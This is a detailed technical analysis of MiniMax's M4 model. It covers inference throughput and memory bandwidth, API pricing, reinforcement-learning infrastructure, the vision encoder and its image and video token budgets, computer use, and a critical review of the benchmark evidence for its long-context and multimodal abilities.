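It also compares different models on different chips, so it can't show that the 950DT is as good as a GB300. The more likely explanation is that M4 needs much less memory per user. Running both models on both chips would separate the effect of the chip from the effect of the model.

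The result also depends on the context length, which the text of the launch page doesn't give. The memory bandwidth required suggests that it was well short of a million tokens. At that length, M4 reads 2.2 GB of index keys for every token it produces, so 1,589 tokens per second would take 3.5 TB/s. Huawei's 950DT has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, half the 8 TB/s NVIDIA gives for the GB300. The index keys alone would use 86% of that 4 TB/s, and the chip also has to read the model's weights. Speculative decoding could ease this, because several tokens can share one pass over the index keys. Without it, 1,589 tokens per second is not possible at a million tokens. At 128,000 tokens, reading the index keys would take only about 0.44 TB/s.

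The result also depends on the speed per user. A provider can serve many users slowly on each chip or fewer users faster, so each model has a curve of throughput against speed. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, uses the point at 100 tokens per second. Above about 130 tokens per second, M4's curve drops below those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300, according to *MiniMax M4 출시*.

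This is expected because, with fewer users on a chip, a small cache helps less and reading the weights takes up more of the time, which favours the chip with more bandwidth. The SSDs also have less time to respond, since at 130 tokens per second a layer takes 0.11 milliseconds, about as long as a single read from flash.

M4's users often get more than 100 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis measured 146 through the API, and a tester in 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) saw about 120 in MiniMax Code. If MiniMax served these users on the 950DT, each chip's total throughput at those speeds is probably lower than advertised. But MiniMax may have used other chips, since M4 also runs on the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head.

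On 6 December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, made a bigger claim, that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of efficiency or the starting point.

### Paying for a long context

M4's API price for cached input, meaning input that MiniMax still has in storage, is $0.05 per million tokens, and it affects the cost of running agents more than any of M4's other prices. When Artificial Analysis ran M4 through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, the model read 13.9 billion tokens and wrote 143 million, a ratio of 97 to 1. At list prices, the output would cost $443, while the input would cost $11,120 if none of it were cached and $695 if all of it were.

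Cheap storage makes such a discount easier to offer. When a conversation is idle, its index keys can go to SSD as well, and the whole cache for a million tokens then takes up about $25 worth of flash. The provider can keep it for hours and avoid another prefill if the user comes back.

爱范儿 puts M4's price in the range that developers charge for their small, cheap "Flash" models. MiniMax may still be making money at this price. A chip that generates 1,589 tokens per second brings in $17.70 an hour from output alone if it runs constantly. MiniMax paid about $2 an hour for each NVIDIA H800 it rented to train M1. A 950DT may well cost more than that, and prefill also needs chips. But throughput could fall a long way at longer contexts before a chip's revenue no longer covered its cost.

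### Reinforcement learning with a million-token window

MiniMax also needs efficient decoding for its own training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the choices behind good results more likely. For an agent, an attempt is a long series of written steps, tool calls and tool results in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The model decodes every step, and its cache grows as it does for a customer's agent.

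M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much computation as its pretraining, and reinforcement learning and evaluation together account for 30% to 40% of the company's research computing, according to MiniMax's launch page.

MiniMax runs this training with its own system, Forge. According to MiniMax's *Forge*, the first version trained M2.5 with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens in more than 100,000 different agent programs and environments. Its main achievement was to work with any agent program, including those whose inner workings it can't access. MiniMax reports that Forge V2.0 extended the window to one million tokens, for a model of about 3 trillion parameters on a cluster of 10,000 chips.

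Training with a window of 200,000 tokens gives a model no examples of using text from 600,000 tokens earlier. Some of the tasks MiniMax has in mind are long enough to require this. In one demonstration, M4 worked for 24 hours and made more than 4,000 tool calls to build a web browser with about 120,000 lines of code, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026). If each call and its result took 250 tokens, 4,000 of them would fill M4's one-million-token window. Many results, such as the contents of a file, are much longer, so an agent on such a job probably has to shorten its history even with a window that size.

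One problem with training on long attempts is that they vary so much in length. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt with 5,000 tokens of output takes 50 seconds of decoding and one with 100,000 takes 17 minutes, plus the time the tools take. Most chips would stand idle if training waited for the slowest attempt in every batch, so Forge schedules attempts asynchronously, and training can continue while some are still running. A simple version of this would train the model mostly on short tasks, because they finish first. MiniMax says Forge's scheduling takes the distribution of the training data into account.

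Asynchronous training also means that the model may have changed by the time an attempt is ready to learn from. For each token, the program can compute the ratio r between the probability that the current model gives it and the probability it had when the model wrote it. Older algorithms such as PPO stop learning from a token in a successful attempt once r rises above a limit. MiniMax used its own algorithm, CISPO, for M4, as it had for M1. CISPO limits the token's weight instead, so the token adds

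min(r, c) · A · ∇ log π(token)

to the gradient. Here c is the limit, A measures how much better than average the attempt was, and π is the current model's probability for the token. With a limit of 2 and a ratio of 5, PPO would ignore the token, while CISPO would count it with a weight of 2. MiniMax developed CISPO because PPO's rule tended to exclude rare words like "however" and "wait", at which a model often changes direction in its reasoning.

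Sparse attention could add another source of mismatch. If two blocks have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can make the training software select a different block from the one M4 used when it wrote the token. The training software would then give the token a different probability, even with the same parameters. Rounding differences are likely because several types of chip are in use.

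Hardware failures are another problem. If each of 10,000 chips failed once every five years, one would fail about every four and a half hours, or about five times during a 24-hour attempt. According to MiniMax's launch page, a single failure no longer interrupts training because the training and inference software, the clusters and the sandboxes are fault-tolerant.

Learning from a finished attempt takes far more memory than producing it. To calculate the gradients, the training program needs results from every layer for every token. Even if it stores only one vector per token and layer and recomputes everything else, a million tokens take

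1,000,000 × 68 layers × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 975 GB

where 7,168 is the length of M4's vectors. A single attempt would fill almost seven chips with 144 GB each, before counting any weights, so the program has to divide it among many chips. MFlashKV doesn't solve this, because it stores keys and values for decoding.

### Before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model to use a long context from scratch, because a million-token attempt may produce a single score, while a pretraining text of the same length gives the model a million tokens to predict. M4 must have learned most of this skill before reinforcement learning, and how MiniMax taught it is much less clear than how it ran the reinforcement learning.

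MiniMax lengthened the training texts in stages for MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, which suggests it did the same for M4. It used about 140 billion tokens of long text to prepare its 109-billion-parameter test model for a context of 128,000 tokens, and M4 probably needed a similar stage with texts up to eight times as long. Such texts are scarce, since a million tokens is longer than almost any book, so MiniMax may have had to build many of them from code repositories, collections of related documents or records of agents at work.

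## Images and video: from a separate vision model to M4

Images and video use up M4's one million tokens quickly. At M3's rates, one full-HD screenshot takes about as many tokens as 2,000 words of English, so an agent that works from screenshots needs a long context sooner than one that reads only text.

Developers can give a language model vision in two ways. The older way starts from a finished text model. The developer adds a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a series of vectors, and trains a small projector network to convert those vectors into a form the text model can use. Some further training on images with text usually follows. The other way is to train a natively multimodal model on text, images and video together from the start of pretraining.

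A multimodal model can have a vision encoder and a projector whether or not it is native, and M3 has both parts. "Native" describes the training, so a diagram of a model's parts won't show whether the term applies.

Adding vision later is cheaper, and the developer can reuse a working text model. But that model learned its internal representations from text alone, and the projector has to fit images into them. More training can adapt the text layers but risks weakening what they already do well. Native training avoids this because the layers learn from text and images while they are still forming. However, the developer has to choose the data mixture before knowing how well it works, and a mistake is expensive to fix.

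### MiniMax's route to native training

MiniMax began with the older method when it built MiniMax-VL-01 in January 2025. An early MiniMax price list includes text and images as inputs for MiniMax-Text-01, but not video.

MiniMax then dropped vision from M2. The model's input and output were both text, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and MiniMax labelled it a text-generation model. The later M2 models also seem to have lacked vision, since MiniMax's API reference, *Chat Completions API (OpenAI-compatible)*, lists image and video understanding as new in M3.

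M3 brought back the million-token window and vision in June 2026, and added video. Its model card describes "mixed-modality training from the very first step", which MiniMax says fuses text, image and video more deeply.

That benefit is plausible, but showing it would require comparing two models that differ only in when images are added to training. MiniMax's 109-billion-parameter experiment doesn't provide this comparison, because its three versions differed only in their attention. According to MiniMax's launch page, M4 is also natively multimodal, but its scores can't isolate the effect of native training either.

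### From pixels to vectors

M4's vision encoder has 631 million parameters, according to TrustList. A software directory is a weak source for such a figure, but it agrees with what is known about M3. Hugging Face's *MiniMax-M3-VL*, the documentation for running M3 with a popular software library, gives the dimensions of M3's encoder: 32 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and an inner width of 5,120 in the feed-forward part. The main matrices then contain

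32 × (4 × 1,280² + 2 × 1,280 × 5,120) = 629 million parameters

The input layer and some smaller parts bring the encoder's total to 631 million parameters. MiniMax may well have kept the same encoder design for M4, but the matching dimensions are only suggestive, because ViT-Huge, a standard vision network from 2020, has them too. The encoder makes up about 0.02% of M4's parameters.

M3 processes a screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels as follows:

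1. The software resizes it slightly, to 1,932 × 1,092, so that both sides are multiples of 28.
2. It cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, 10,764 in all. The encoder multiplies the colour values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector.
3. The vectors pass through the 32 encoder layers. Attention here runs in both directions, as NVIDIA's *vision encoder* documentation describes, so a patch at the top left can draw on one at the bottom right.
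4. The model combines each square of four neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 2,691 vectors, and the projector gives them the length that the language model uses. That is 6,144 numbers in M3 and would be 7,168 in M4.
5. The 2,691 vectors replace placeholder tokens at the point in the text where the user inserted the image.

Each visual token thus stands for an area of 28 × 28 pixels. An icon on a toolbar may fit inside one.

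The encoder processes video frames in pairs. Each patch covers the same 14 × 14 pixels in two successive frames, so two frames use as many tokens as one still image of the same size. For a still image, the software repeats the image to make a pair, and the encoder processes it the same way.

The encoder also represents each patch's position, using rotary position embedding. M4 uses the same method for word order, but the encoder divides the rotated numbers into three bands. The rotation depends on the patch's time in one band, its vertical position in another and its horizontal position in the third. The score between two patches can then depend on their separation in each of these dimensions, so the encoder can distinguish a ball that is further right from the same ball a moment later.

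### Visual tokens in M4's layers

According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, an encoder called MiniMax ViT converts images into vectors, which then pass through the same MSA2 attention and mixture-of-experts layers as text. Visual tokens therefore also add to the KV cache. Each token takes 19,584 bytes, including the index keys, so a screenshot of 2,691 tokens takes 53 MB, most of which MFlashKV can keep on SSD.

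It is unclear whether M4 routes visual tokens to experts differently from text tokens. *MiniMax M4 출시* specifies that *text* tokens pass through 4 of the 384 routed experts, so the number may be different for images. For M3, Hugging Face's documentation gives a single setting of four experts per token for all inputs. If M4 uses a different number for images, the figure of 66 billion active parameters would not apply to them.

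The encoder adds little computation. With M3's dimensions, it would take about 33 trillion operations to encode the screenshot, while processing the resulting 2,691 tokens with M4's active parameters would take about 355 trillion, again assuming four experts per token.

Sparse attention may prevent any single layer of M4 from attending to a whole full-HD screenshot at once. M4 selects 128 blocks of 16 tokens, or 2,048 tokens, and the screenshot would take more than that if M4 encodes images at M3's rate. A layer of M3 can attend to the whole screenshot because it can cover up to 7,808 tokens.

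This is less limiting than it sounds, because the encoder has already mixed information from the whole image into each vector, and M4 makes a new selection in every layer and for every token it writes. The shape of the blocks also matters. If visual tokens run row by row, as is usual, a block of 16 covers a strip 448 pixels wide and 28 high. That suits a line of text on a web page, but a scroll bar down the side of the screen crosses 39 rows and needs a block for each, nearly a third of the 128. Following one small object through a minute of video, at one frame per second, takes at least 30 blocks.

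### What M4 accepts

*MiniMax M4 출시* and TrustList list text, images and video as M4's inputs, but Artificial Analysis lists only text and images.

M4 almost certainly can process video. The summary of the technical report describes it as one model for text, images and video, and M3 already had a video encoder and an API that accepted video. It would be strange for MiniMax to drop video from a larger successor that it still calls natively multimodal. Artificial Analysis's listing may be incomplete, since none of the nine tests in its Intelligence Index appears to involve video. The listing could also be correct about the API alone, if MiniMax hadn't enabled video there when Artificial Analysis compiled the page. Anyone with an API key can check whether it accepts video now by sending a short clip.

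M3's API is the best guide to the practical details. A message can contain text, images and video:

| | Formats | Largest file |
|---|---|---|
| Image | JPEG, PNG, GIF, WEBP | 10 MB |
| Video, by link or inside the request | MP4, AVI, MOV, MKV | 50 MB |
| Video, uploaded beforehand | MP4, AVI, MOV, MKV | 512 MB |

Users have no way to send audio to M4, and none of the descriptions of the model lists audio as an input. A video's soundtrack is probably lost too, because the vision encoder processes only frames. M4 could read the slides in a recorded lecture, but a user who wanted a summary would have to supply a transcript of what the lecturer said.

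M4 outputs text, including code and instructions to other software. MiniMax sells separate models for video (H3), pictures (H3 Image) and speech (Speech 2.8). H3 takes a text prompt and optional image, video or audio references, according to *MiniMax-H3*, a guide from GMI Cloud, which rents out access to the model. MiniMax's early price list already had separate models for pictures, video and speech. An agent can combine M4 with these models, for example by using MiniMax's command-line tool to request a picture or video.

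### How many images and how much video fit

MiniMax's documentation for M3 gives rough token counts for images at three levels of detail. If M4 uses about as many, its window holds:

| Detail | Tokens per image | Images in one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | up to about 600 | 1,700 or more |
| Default | often 1,000 to 3,000 | about 330 to 1,000 |
| Default, largest images | about 5,000 | 200 |
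| High, largest images | 15,000 or more | 67 or fewer |

The token counts for the default level are consistent with the encoder's dimensions. The encoder's standard image size is 2,016 × 2,016 pixels, or 72 × 72 = 5,184 tokens. In the documentation's example, a request with a portrait photograph and a short question used 1,366 tokens, while a question without an image used 172, so the photograph took roughly 1,200.

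Low detail saves tokens by shrinking the image. Six hundred tokens cover about 914 × 514 pixels of a widescreen image, so the software has to reduce a full-HD screenshot to less than half its width. Letters 12 pixels high would shrink to under 6, and M4 would probably struggle to read them.

For video, a programmer can choose how many frames per second the model sees, from 0.2 to 5, with a default of 1. The documentation gives no token count per frame, but M3's encoder allows an estimate. A pair of frames at 1,280 × 720 pixels takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens. A million tokens then hold 836 pairs, or 1,672 frames:

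| Size of the frames the model sees | One frame every 5 seconds | 1 frame per second | 5 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 360 | 9.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 22 minutes |
| 1,280 × 720 | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

These are upper limits, since the user's question and M4's reasoning also take up part of the context window. They assume that M4 pairs frames as M3 does, and they depend on the size to which the software shrinks each frame. The user can limit that size, but MiniMax doesn't state the default.

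A feature film therefore fits only at some settings. At one frame every five seconds, M4 could follow the scenes of a two-hour film but miss a gesture that lasts a second. Using more frames would require smaller frames or a shorter film. A 28-minute video must also be under 512 MB, which allows about 2.4 megabits per second, enough for reasonable quality at 1,280 × 720. At 50 MB, the same video would have only a tenth of that bitrate.

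Filling M4's context window with text costs $0.80 at list price, and filling it with video costs the same if MiniMax charges visual tokens at the ordinary input rate.

### Using a computer by sight

MiniMax introduced M3 as a model that can operate a desktop computer, and it lists computer use among M4's strengths. A computer-use agent usually works in a loop. It receives a screenshot and outputs an instruction, such as a click at specific coordinates. A program then carries out the instruction and returns a new screenshot.

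A model that reads only text can also operate some software, through the code of a web page or the lists of buttons and labels that operating systems provide for screen readers. This works well for forms but fails when a program draws its own interface without labels, or when the content is visual. For example, 爱范儿 had M4 edit a batch of photographs in Adobe Lightroom. A list of labels could give the position of the exposure slider, but it wouldn't show whether a face is too dark.

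Screenshots make these tasks long. At 2,691 tokens each, about 370 of them fill M4's window, not counting anything the model writes. An agent that takes a screenshot after every click could fill the window within a single long task. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports that M2 accepted up to 204,000 tokens of input, which is enough for 75 such screenshots, but M2 could not process images.

With 300 screenshots in the history, each step costs about 65 cents at the full input price and 4 cents at the cached price. A developer can also save money by deleting old screenshots or sending them at low detail, but if they are deleted, the agent can't check what a page looked like before it changed a setting.

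### Drawing with code

Many of the pictures and animations people posted after M4's launch were made with code. The Chinese blogger 橘AI tested M4 for two days and had it make web pages, a skiing game and a drawing of an orange with its own lighting (*测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, 2026). 爱范儿 had it build 3D scenes, also with code.

M4 creates an image by writing a program that a browser or graphics engine turns into pixels, whereas an image generator such as H3 Image produces the pixels itself. For an orange, the code might define a circle, fill it with a gradient from light to dark and put a pale spot where the light falls. M4 cannot output frames, so its "video production" must rely on code that animates a web page or on other tools.

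When an image or animation is made with code, the user can change one colour or the speed of the animation without altering the rest. Lettering is spelled correctly if the text in the code is right, and a 3D scene can be viewed from any side. But the code has to describe everything in shapes, colours and formulas, which makes a convincing photograph of a person nearly impossible. An image generator does that much better but offers less exact control.

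None of this requires vision, since a text-only model can also write code that draws an orange. Some do it well because they have learned from many examples how code and pictures correspond. Good-looking results from M4 are therefore not evidence that it looked at them.

Vision helps when the first attempt goes wrong. Code can run without errors and still put a caption on top of a button, or leave a 3D model half buried in the floor with the camera facing a wall. A text-only model could compute some of these positions from the code, but for a complicated page it would have to reproduce the browser's layout calculations. A model with vision can open the page, take a screenshot, see the covered button and fix the code. For an animation or a game it needs several frames, because a single one won't show that a character slides when it should be walking.

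Each check takes time as well as tokens. 橘AI found that M4 took ten minutes or more to make a web page, and attributed this to the model's long reasoning. If each correction triggers more long reasoning, users in a hurry may prefer to look at the page themselves and describe the fault in a sentence.

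## How M4's long-context and multimodal performance was tested

MiniMax compared M4 with other models on 30 benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis ran it through the nine tests of its Intelligence Index. The results are good evidence that M4 is a far better agent than M3, especially for programming. But none of the tests named in the launch coverage appears to directly measure M4's million-token window or its understanding of video, so the evidence for those is weaker.

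### Finding a fact and using a whole document

Suppose a model receives ten years of a company's board minutes, about 900,000 tokens. To answer "How much did the board pay for the Leeds warehouse?", the model only has to find one sentence and copy the figure. No single sentence answers "Which decisions did the board later reverse?", so the model has to identify hundreds of decisions and compare each with everything that came after it. The word "reverse" may never appear in the minutes, which may just record, four years after the purchase, that the company has sold the warehouse.

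The sentence about the price takes up two or three of M4's 16-token blocks, and each layer can select 128 blocks. The decisions and their reversals could be spread across thousands of blocks, so M4 would have to collect them over many selections, probably writing down intermediate results as it reasons.

Needle-in-a-haystack tests contain only easy questions. MiniMax claimed that MiniMax-Text-01 scored 100%, but The Decoder's *MiniMax introduces AI models with record context length for agents* pointed out that Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro had also achieved a perfect score.

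The length of the input matters as much as the kind of question. According to Raschka, the sliding-window version of M2 that fell 18 points behind full attention at 128,000 tokens had matched it at 32,000, where both scored 99 on two RULER tasks. Testing only at the shorter length would not have shown the difference.

### A long task can fit in a short context

Tests of agents measure something different, because an agent can complete a long task without using a long context. Suppose an agent has to translate the comments in 3,000 source files of 2,000 tokens each, and it saves each translated file and clears its history before opening the next. The job could take a day and involves reading six million tokens, but the agent never needs more than a few thousand at a time. The question about the board minutes, by contrast, takes a single request and nearly fills M4's window.

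Total token counts don't reveal how long the context was. An agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 200 steps sends

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 200,000 = 20.1 million tokens

although the context never exceeds 200,000. The 13.9 billion input tokens that Artificial Analysis counted for M4 would cover about 690 runs like this one, none of which would use more than a fifth of the window.

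Long agent tasks mainly test whether a model can plan, notice its mistakes and keep going. Some also produce very long contexts, but readers can tell which ones do only if the tester publishes the longest context each run reached.

MiniMax reported a score for M3 on LOCA-Bench, which gives an agent tasks while controlling how much information the environment returns. This lets testers see how performance changes as the context grows.

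### Does M4 have a long-context score?

There is no known M4 score on RULER, HELMET, MRCR or a similar test, from MiniMax or anyone else. Artificial Analysis's index includes none of these tests. MiniMax's technical report may contain such a score, since it covers 30 benchmarks and the key results in *MiniMax M4 출시* include only six of them.

MiniMax did publish scores at a million tokens for MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, but both models used lightning attention, which the company has since abandoned.

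M1's results show why a long-context score has to be reported with the context length. According to MiniMax, the version with an 80,000-token output limit scored 73.4 on MRCR at 128,000 tokens and 56.2 at a million. At both lengths it scored slightly lower than the version with a 40,000-token limit, so the higher limit didn't help it find the right item.

Outsiders could fill this gap without M4's weights by asking the model 100 questions at each of four context lengths: 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and one million tokens. This would take about 190 million input tokens and cost about $150 at M4's list price, plus the cost of the answers. With 100 questions per length, each score would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, which is too large to rank M4 against a close rival but small enough to reveal a drop as large as M1's.

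Some questions should require combining facts, because M4 could find a planted sentence at every length and still miss half of the reversed decisions in the board minutes.

### MiniMax's 30 benchmarks

In the technical report's comparison, M4 ranks first among open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. MiniMax counts M4 as open-weight because it plans to release the weights.

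The best closed models are still well ahead. *MiniMax M4 출시* gives two comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

| Test | M4 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33.0 | 48.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 44.0 | 73.3 |

FrontierCode-AA 2.0 tests programming on whole code repositories, and SWE-Marathon consists of long software-engineering tasks. M4's score is about two-thirds of Fable's on the first and 60% on the second.

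The larger gap on SWE-Marathon could come from a weakness with long contexts, but it could also come from small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 44% of such tasks, while one with 98.5% accuracy per step completes 74%. That difference is almost exactly the gap between M4 and Fable, and it would appear even if every task fit within 50,000 tokens.

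Some of the 30 comparisons are not like for like. 박 points out three problems, which affect four benchmarks.

In Code Arena, people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one. The other models' scores come from these votes, but M4's comes from an automatic evaluation called AutoEval. M4's score could therefore be too high or too low. For example, it would be too high if AutoEval scores elaborate animation higher than people would. The blogger 橘AI reported that by 6 December, M4 ranked first among open-source models on Arena's code and agent leaderboards. If that ranking came from people's votes, it supports MiniMax's claim.

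M3.1 Flash, another MiniMax model, graded the answers in two finance benchmarks. M3.1 Flash and M4 were probably trained on much of the same data, so they may make the same errors, and M3.1 Flash may accept wrong answers that a different grader would reject. MiniMax could easily check this by having another company's model grade the same answers.

The remaining problem is with OSWorld, a test of computer use. Fable and M4 were scored on different sets of tasks, so the difference between their scores means little. This problem doesn't affect M4's rank among open-weight models, because Fable is closed.

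This leaves three benchmarks on which unequal grading could have changed the open-weight ranking. M4 is first on at least 24 of the other 27. Grading is unlikely to explain a lead this broad, but MiniMax chose the benchmarks and could have favoured ones that suit M4.

### The results from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis chose its own tests and ran them through M4's API, so its results are the best outside check on MiniMax's claims. M4 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 19 for M3. IT之家 reports some of the individual results:

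| | M4 | M3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 19 | 47 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 56% | 2% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 43% | under 1% | – |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33% | – | 25% |
| Average cost per task | $1.74 | – | $3.68 |

M4 and Kimi have the same overall score but different strengths. Kimi is 12 points ahead on Terminal-Bench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands, while M4 is 8 points ahead on repository-level programming. M4 also beats two other Chinese models on the programming test, scoring 33% against 28% for GLM-5.4 and 26% for Qwen4 Max. The outside tester's 33% for M4 matches the 33.0 in MiniMax's own table.

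Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59 on the same index, according to 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026). MiniMax's head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, expects M4.1 to narrow the gap but doesn't promise it will overtake Opus.

橘AI ranks M4 12th, behind 11 closed models, while Artificial Analysis's page ranks it 41st of 99 in its price class. The gap is probably because Artificial Analysis counts several settings of the same model separately.

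To reach its score, M4 also produced twice as much text as the median for comparable models, and it took 16.9 minutes per task against a median of 12.9. Artificial Analysis lists the maximum reasoning effort as M4's default. A user who wants faster answers may have to choose a lower level, which could reduce the quality.

The names and uses of the nine tests indicate only roughly which involve long inputs or images. GDP.pdf is the most likely to involve both, because PDFs can run to hundreds of pages and contain charts and scans. But if a tester converts the PDF to plain text first, the model receives no images.

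AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA are part of Artificial Analysis's separate indexes for finance and for business operations, so they probably involve office work with documents or business software. In the two Terminal-Bench tests and FrontierCode-AA, a model can build up a long history of commands and code. The other three tests can be very hard without being long. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, HLE-Diamond is a set of expert questions, and CritPt consists of research problems in physics.

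The index combines nine tests into a single number, so it doesn't show long-context performance separately, even if several of the tests use long inputs. If none of the tasks exceeds 500,000 tokens, a model could perform very badly beyond that length without losing a point.

### Screens, documents and video

In its post on Forge V2.0, MiniMax claims that M4 sets a new record for open-weight models in multimodal reasoning. Most of the published figures are about code. OSWorld is the only visual benchmark among the key results in *MiniMax M4 출시*.

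OSWorld gives a model tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as changing a spreadsheet or a system setting. A script then checks the state of the computer to see whether the model succeeded, which is stricter than asking people whether the result looks right. The tasks test whether a model can find and click a button as well as recognize one.

However, the test does not always measure vision. A tester can give the model screenshots, the operating system's list of labels, or both. A model that gets the labels could do well with little or no use of images. Only a run with screenshots alone shows how well M4 operates a computer by sight.

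For document reading, the best comparison would be with M3. When MiniMax launched M3, it reported that the model had beaten one of Google's Gemini models on OmniDocBench. In that test, a model converts pages with text, tables and formulas into a structured form, which a program compares with a correct version. A misread digit in a table counts as an error even if the model understands what the table is about.

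OmniDocBench tests models one page at a time, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can use a long document. At 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per page, the rate MiniMax gives for M3's images, a 300-page annual report with scanned charts takes 300,000 to 900,000 tokens. To check whether the sales chart on page 12 agrees with a table on page 280, M4 would need to use its long context and vision together. This combination is the main attraction of a multimodal model with a million-token window. No published score for M4 on this kind of test has been found.

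The same is true of video. MiniMax knows how to run video tests, because it used six of them in its experiments with MSA. Some questions about a video, such as "What sport are they playing?", need only one frame, so a model that handles only still images could answer them. Others, such as "Did the driver brake before the light changed?", require several frames in the right order.

A good way to test M4's video understanding would be to ask the same questions with one frame, with all the frames and with the frames in random order. If the scores were the same, M4 would be answering from single images. Varying the length of the video would also test long context, provided the frame rate stayed constant. If the software drops frames to fit a longer video, M4 may fail because the important moment was missing from its input.

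### M4's improvement has several causes

The rise from 19 to 47 on the Intelligence Index can't be credited to MSA2 alone, because M4 is also far larger than M3, with 2.9 times as many parameters active for each token.

MiniMax also changed the training, and calls large-scale reinforcement learning the "core engine" behind M4's gains. It trained specialist models in 28 fields, such as coding, and then merged them into one. 凤凰网科技 reports that during merging, the final model writes its own answers and several specialists act as its teachers. MiniMax also used early versions of M4 to help prepare data and monitor training.

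MiniMax had also changed in ways unrelated to how a layer selects blocks. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said that only one department had worked on the language model for M3, while the whole company worked on M4. MiniMax had also rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year.

MiniMax's experiments give a more specific reason to doubt that better attention explains most of the improvement. MSA did about as well as full attention on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. If MSA loses almost nothing at those lengths, MSA2 has almost no lost performance to recover. M3 also scored only 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, probably because it lacked the skills for the tasks rather than because it overlooked a few details in the right text.

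MSA2 may have contributed indirectly. Its smaller cache makes it cheaper for M4 to generate text, and reinforcement learning requires enormous amounts of text. On its launch page, MiniMax credits M4's high throughput with making reinforcement learning possible at large scale and low cost. If so, MSA2 helped improve M4 by making more training affordable, rather than by making it more accurate at finding information.

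Testing M3 and M4 at several context lengths would better show what MSA2 does. Suppose M3's score fell from 60 to 40 between 128,000 and one million tokens, while M4's fell from 80 to 75. M4's higher score at 128,000 tokens would reflect its greater general ability, and its smaller drop would suggest that it handles length better. This comparison would remove much of the effect of model size and require only access to the two models. The smaller drop could still come from training rather than MSA2, since M4's reinforcement learning used contexts of up to a million tokens.

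### The browser demonstration

In one of MiniMax's examples of a long task, M4 built a web browser in 24 hours. According to 凤凰网科技, M4 started from an empty folder and wrote the browser in Rust, including an HTML parser, a layout system, a graphics renderer and a JavaScript engine. M4 averaged about one tool call every 22 seconds and repeatedly ran its program to find and correct errors.

At ten tokens per line, the browser's 120,000 lines alone come to 1.2 million tokens, more than M4's window holds. M4 must therefore have saved its work in files and reread the parts it needed, or divided the job among several contexts. A model with a 200,000-token window might manage the same job with more rereading.

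The browser M4 built is a demonstration rather than a test, because MiniMax chose the task and there is no score or comparison. It isn't clear how many attempts came before this one or how many websites the browser displays correctly. Browser developers share a large public collection of checks called Web Platform Tests. The percentage that M4's browser passes would show how much of a browser M4 had built, and other models could attempt the same task for comparison.

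### What journalists and users tried

The technology site 爱范儿 had early access to M4 and tried it on a range of tasks. The site based many of them on popular demonstrations but wrote its own instructions, which makes it less likely that the exact tasks were in M4's training data.

Of these, its photo-editing trial is the best evidence of vision. Adobe's Lightroom Classic gives almost no information to the operating system's accessibility tools, so M4 had to work from what was on the screen. At first it applied a preset to one photograph at a time, but this was slow, so it returned to the library view and used a batch function. The job took 16 minutes. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash had needed 40 minutes for the same number of photographs because it edited them one by one.

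M4's vision was clearly good enough for it to operate the program. The difference in time came mostly from a better plan, so it isn't evidence that M4 processes images more accurately than DeepSeek's model.

In another trial, one copy of M4 advised while a second built a website component for choosing stadium seats. They produced a 3D stadium with nearly 50,000 seats and a view from each one. The work took an hour and a half and required more than 7,000 lines of code. Another Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours with the same instructions. M4 found and fixed some problems by itself, such as a row of seats blocking the view from the row behind.

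Assuming ten tokens per line, the code is about 70,000 tokens long, or 7% of M4's one-million-token window. One copy of M4 writing without a break for 90 minutes, at the 120 tokens per second that 爱范儿 measured, would have produced about 650,000 tokens, which would still fit in the window.

爱范儿 also asked M4 to imitate Apple's desktop in a browser, then to add a working web browser and fix a fault in the music player. M4 found the cause of the fault without breaking the other functions, which many models fail to do. M4 was weak at human figures, and their faces in particular lacked detail. For office work, the site praised M4's seven-slide business review and its long market report on folding phones, but rated M4 below Google's Gemini 4 models.

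橘AI's two-day trial was less favourable. M4 made a better skiing game than OpenAI's Sol but a worse one than Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger preferred the look of M4's web designs to those of Sol and DeepSeek's Flash model, but found it clearly behind that of Google's Neon and Claude Fable. For a podcast's website, M4 produced an animated sunrise that the blogger found showier than Neon's spinning vinyl record, which the podcast had already adopted.

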